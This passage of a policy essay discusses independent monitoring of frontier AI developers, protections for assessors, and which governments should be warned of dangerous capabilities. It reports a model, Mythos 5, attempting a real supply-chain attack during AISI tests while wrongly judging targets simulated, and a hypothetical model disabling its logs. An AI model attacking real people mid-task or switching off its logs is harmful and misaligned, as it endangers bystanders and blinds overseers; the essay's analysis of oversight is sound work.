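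The prospect of a future job with a developer probably creates a bigger conflict of interest for an assessor than a past job does. Frontier developers can pay far more than a nonprofit, and an assessor who hopes for an offer may hesitate to embarrass a potential employer. Banking law bars senior examiners from taking a paid position at a bank they examined for a year after leaving the agency, and the Comptroller's office moves its lead examiners to another bank after at most five years. The open letter's general rule on conflicts has no such waiting period. A one-year ban seems reasonable for assessors who lead a review, provided the monitor pays them enough to accept it, but applying it to junior staff could deter the few available specialists.

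A monitor may fear losing access more than losing money. A small group that has spent months learning one developer's systems has little else to offer if that developer shuts it out. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it publicly criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and still received much wider access in October. METR also works at OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on a single developer. But Anthropic's chief executive had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and dropping the best-known one after a critical review would have looked very bad. A less famous monitor might not get the same treatment.

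### Secrets, lawsuits and the right to warn

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists leaks, cost and damage to a company's reputation as the main drawbacks of outside review. Embedding monitors reduces the risk of leaks, but if monitors were assigned, a developer could no longer refuse one with careless habits, so the licensing body would have to test each monitor's security first. A monitor that worked at two competing developers should use a separate team for each, or one company's training methods could reach the other through a casual conversation.

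Security rules shouldn't prevent an urgent warning. Suppose an assessor looking into the missing logs at the imagined model's developer comes across the virus trial, which the contract doesn't cover. The developer tells the assessor to forget it, but the assessor wants to tell the health department before the June release.

American law gives little protection to an outside assessor who discloses a dangerous capability. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Building a model that helps biologists work with a dangerous virus may not violate any law. California's SB 53 protects a developer's own employees in certain safety roles, so it probably wouldn't cover an assessor employed by METR.

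The open letter asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for limits on confidentiality agreements. Legislators could go further and protect any assessor who honestly believes that a danger is serious and reports it to a named government office, even if the belief proves wrong. The protection should cover a confidential report to that office, but not posting a working attack online. It should also override any contract, because a monitor eager for access might agree to give up the right to report.

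Victims might also sue a monitor that called a model low-risk if someone then used the model to shut down hospitals, and few nonprofits could pay the damages. Fear of such lawsuits could lead monitors to write reports too vague to rely on. A law could protect monitors from liability for honest mistakes, but not for false statements they made knowingly or recklessly.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests using developers' liability to encourage them to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear companies accept federal requirements, and the law caps what they owe after an accident. An AI developer could likewise receive a cap in return for certification by a federal body. This might persuade a company to open its records voluntarily. But it would also make a certificate worth billions of dollars, which would increase the pressure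 on whoever issued it. As the paper acknowledges, a cap doesn't reduce the harm, so victims or taxpayers would bear the losses above it. Offering a cap would be unwise until the certifiers had shown that they could refuse to certify a developer.

### Signs that a monitor deserves trust

An outsider who can't see the confidential evidence can still check several things:

- The monitor has published a conclusion that the developer disliked, and a year later it still had its access and funding.
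- It lists its income, including free computing credits and product sales, and names any assessors who used to work for the developer or own its shares.
- Someone other than the developer chose it, or the developer has to explain publicly why it dismissed a monitor.
- Its reports state which requests for access the developer refused, and each redaction has a reason and an end date.
- A second team has repeated some of its tests and published the differences.
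- It can take an urgent danger to a named government office without the developer's permission.

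## Which country's government should be told

An assessor who wants to report an urgent danger to a government office has to know which country's office to contact. So far, developers have mostly gone to the government of the country where they have their headquarters. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that is the United States, although many of the people their models could harm live elsewhere.

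### The case for the home government

The home government can order the developer to act. When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted in June, it could direct Anthropic to restrict them. Britain could have banned domestic sales of both models, but an attacker abroad could still have used them against British hospitals.

American agencies also have classified networks and a long-standing arrangement for sharing intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They can pass a warning to those allies, so the developer doesn't have to judge which foreign officials to trust. That is hard to judge because many foreign agencies have the same conflict of interest as the NSA. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, belongs to GCHQ, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. Each extra government also adds officials and contractors who might leak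 the report.

The White House has given another reason. A senior official told Politico that it wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared new models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Britain would probably want the same if the leading developers were British. But this justifies a head start of only weeks, and the case for it weakens the longer allies wait.

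Sharing a model is also riskier than sharing a written report. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running hacking tests on Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed.

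OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so the problem isn't limited to foreign testers. More testing sites mean more chances of an accident. But AISI's investigation also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, which is useful to every developer and is a good reason to let more than one government test models.

### What other countries have at stake

Banks and hospitals around the world run much the same software. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that an earlier Mythos model led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. Canada's finance minister called it serious enough for all of them to pay attention.

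For an ordinary software flaw, other governments may not need much warning. Microsoft's patch reaches a hospital in Lyon as soon as one in Ohio, whether or not French officials have read the capability report. Other governments have a greater need for warning when there is no patch, or when the exposed system is their own. No American company will check every benefits database or identity card scheme in Europe. In late November, an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The government said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing.

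Foreign defenders have also had to wait for the tools. In June, security leaders called for an end to the export controls on Mythos-class models because the controls put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The testing came three months late, and both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access (Tweakers, *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*).

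Secrecy is also less useful if a rival state is about to find the same capability. If a Chinese laboratory is three months behind an American one, and the United States keeps the capability secret from Germany for those three months, German hospitals will be unprepared when a second government gets the means to attack them.

Whether to tell the rival government depends on the danger. News of a hacking capability would help a hostile state more than it would help that state's victims. But if a particular training method causes the imagined model to switch off its logs, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers knew to avoid that method.

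### How other governments learned of the encryption weaknesses

The American warning of 2 December about encryption is the best recent example of how such news reaches foreign governments. Official statements confirm that Britain received information privately, but not that any foreign government knew before the public did.

The British centre, the NCSC, published advice the same day, urging organisations to follow its existing timetable. That suggests it had some advance notice, though a press office can write a short statement in an afternoon. The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) gives no date for that message in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

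Whitehouse knew enough to distinguish the discovery from Anthropic's published lattice papers, which the NSA had not done. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". Governments generally need an ally's permission to repeat a secret the ally has shared with them, so Britain could reassure its citizens but could give them little information they could check.

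The British and American governments agreed on the danger but set different paces. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office accepted the NSA's view that the threat was serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. The NCSC kept its existing deadlines, including the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse warned that the deadlines "aren't optional". He said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

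*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, recommended that companies, public authorities and other organisations switch quickly to quantum-safe cryptography. Nothing public appears to show whether the Americans had told the BSI anything beforehand. Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that "we were briefed on something" (ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)), so an American internet company may have known more than the German government did.

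Any delay in telling allies would have done harm. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, as Matishak and Martin report, and a foreign ministry that didn't know its encryption was weak would have kept sending messages for them to collect.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain has the most experience of testing American models before release. AISI opened in November 2023 and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depends on the company's goodwill and, as events in September showed, on the US government's.

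In the first week of September, AISI tested Astra, which OpenAI released that Thursday. The same week, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The senior American official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra is compatible with that description only if American agencies had already finished testing the model, or if officials hadn't applied the policy consistently.

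The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted at least five weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. The reversal permits American companies to share models with Britain but doesn't require them to.

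It also left the rules unclear. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public can't check whether officials count AISI as one of the order's trusted partners. If they do, AISI has to wait until the American review ends, which can take up to 30 days.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by sending the British government a written report instead of the model, since the September request, as described in the press, concerned models. But export law can also cover technical information, so a cautious lawyer would want the US government's agreement first. The administration could settle this by publishing one paragraph of the framework, stating which allies a developer may tell, what it may send them and when.

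### The promises made in Seoul

The preference for home governments goes back at least to May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels.

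They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A footnote defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters.

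Under this wording, Anthropic would naturally tell the US government and Zhipu the Chinese government. A company could also treat a foreign institute as a trusted actor, but it didn't have to. The text contained no deadline and no request that the home government pass anything on. It also left unclear which government some companies should tell. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the British and US governments could both reasonably claim to be the one it should tell.

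The commitments were voluntary and concerned safety information in general, but both American and Chinese companies signed them. No later proposal has yet been signed by both.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has proposed a broader agreement. In September he offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal, to be reached through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact".

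*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be "open about what they know" and report incidents promptly, so that governments and the public learn of the dangers. Outside experts should be able to check how well developers handle these dangers. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

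The second guardrail goes further than the Seoul text because it refers to "governments" and the public and doesn't limit the duty to a home government. It also separates risks from incidents, so it could cover a dangerous capability that hasn't hurt anyone. But it doesn't specify which governments, how soon, or in how much detail. A company could claim to meet it by publishing a vague summary at release. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which could fill some of these gaps.

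Britain is asking other countries to agree to AI requirements that its own law doesn't impose. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A domestic duty to report dangerous capabilities would bind few of the leading developers, but it would give Burnham a tested text to show other leaders and settle what Google DeepMind must tell the British government.

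The diplomacy will be hard. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes a plan that has very little time to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

### Three designs for telling other countries

| | Home government passes reports on | Developer notifies several governments | International body receives reports |
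|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which countries hear | Home government | The developer, or a list set by law | The body, under rules its members agree |
| Main risk | Officials delay the warning or favour allies | More leaks, and conflicting orders from different governments | Members withhold anything of military value |
| What rivals must do | Believe a warning they can't verify | Let their own companies report abroad, and not exploit what arrives | Share control of the body, and not punish whoever reports |

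The first design is closest to what happened in December, and making it compulsory has a precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify other countries that might be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though countries may choose to report them.

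Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for AI capabilities with military uses, which would exempt many hacking capabilities from disclosure. Enforcement would also be harder, because a neighbouring country's detectors can pick up fallout but not an undisclosed capability.

If developers notified several governments, no one government could suppress the report. This could work among allies that already exchange secrets, provided the home government consented. Telling rival governments about a hacking capability would be reckless. China's rule on software flaws, for example, can give its intelligence service access to companies' reports, and Beijing has similar grounds to distrust the NSA. Each government would also have to let its companies send sensitive findings to the other, which neither seems likely to do.

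An international AI body could ask for less detail, taking short notices that give the kind of danger, its severity and what defenders should do, but not the methods. It might then notice that laboratories in two rival countries had reached the same capability. The World Health Organization is a possible model. Its rules give governments 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and another 24 to report it if it might become an international emergency. The organisation can also use information from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm it.

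Governments would also have to avoid punishing each other for reporting dangers. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned travel from southern Africa within days. A developer's home government would hesitate to file a notice if rival governments might use it as an excuse to ban the developer's products.

Britain could offer AISI as a starting point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it, and other countries' institutes and evaluators in the United States already use its testing software. But Beijing may doubt Britain's neutrality because it is a close American intelligence partner, especially since Washington interrupted Britain's access in September.

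The designs can also be combined, with the choice among them depending on the danger. For the imagined model, Washington could send the hacking results to allied cyber agencies within a fixed number of days and record its reasons for leaving any agency out. Health agencies in several countries could receive the conclusions of the virus trial without its methods. A short notice about the missing logs could go to the government of every country with a frontier developer, including China, because it would help them prevent the same failure without giving them a weapon.
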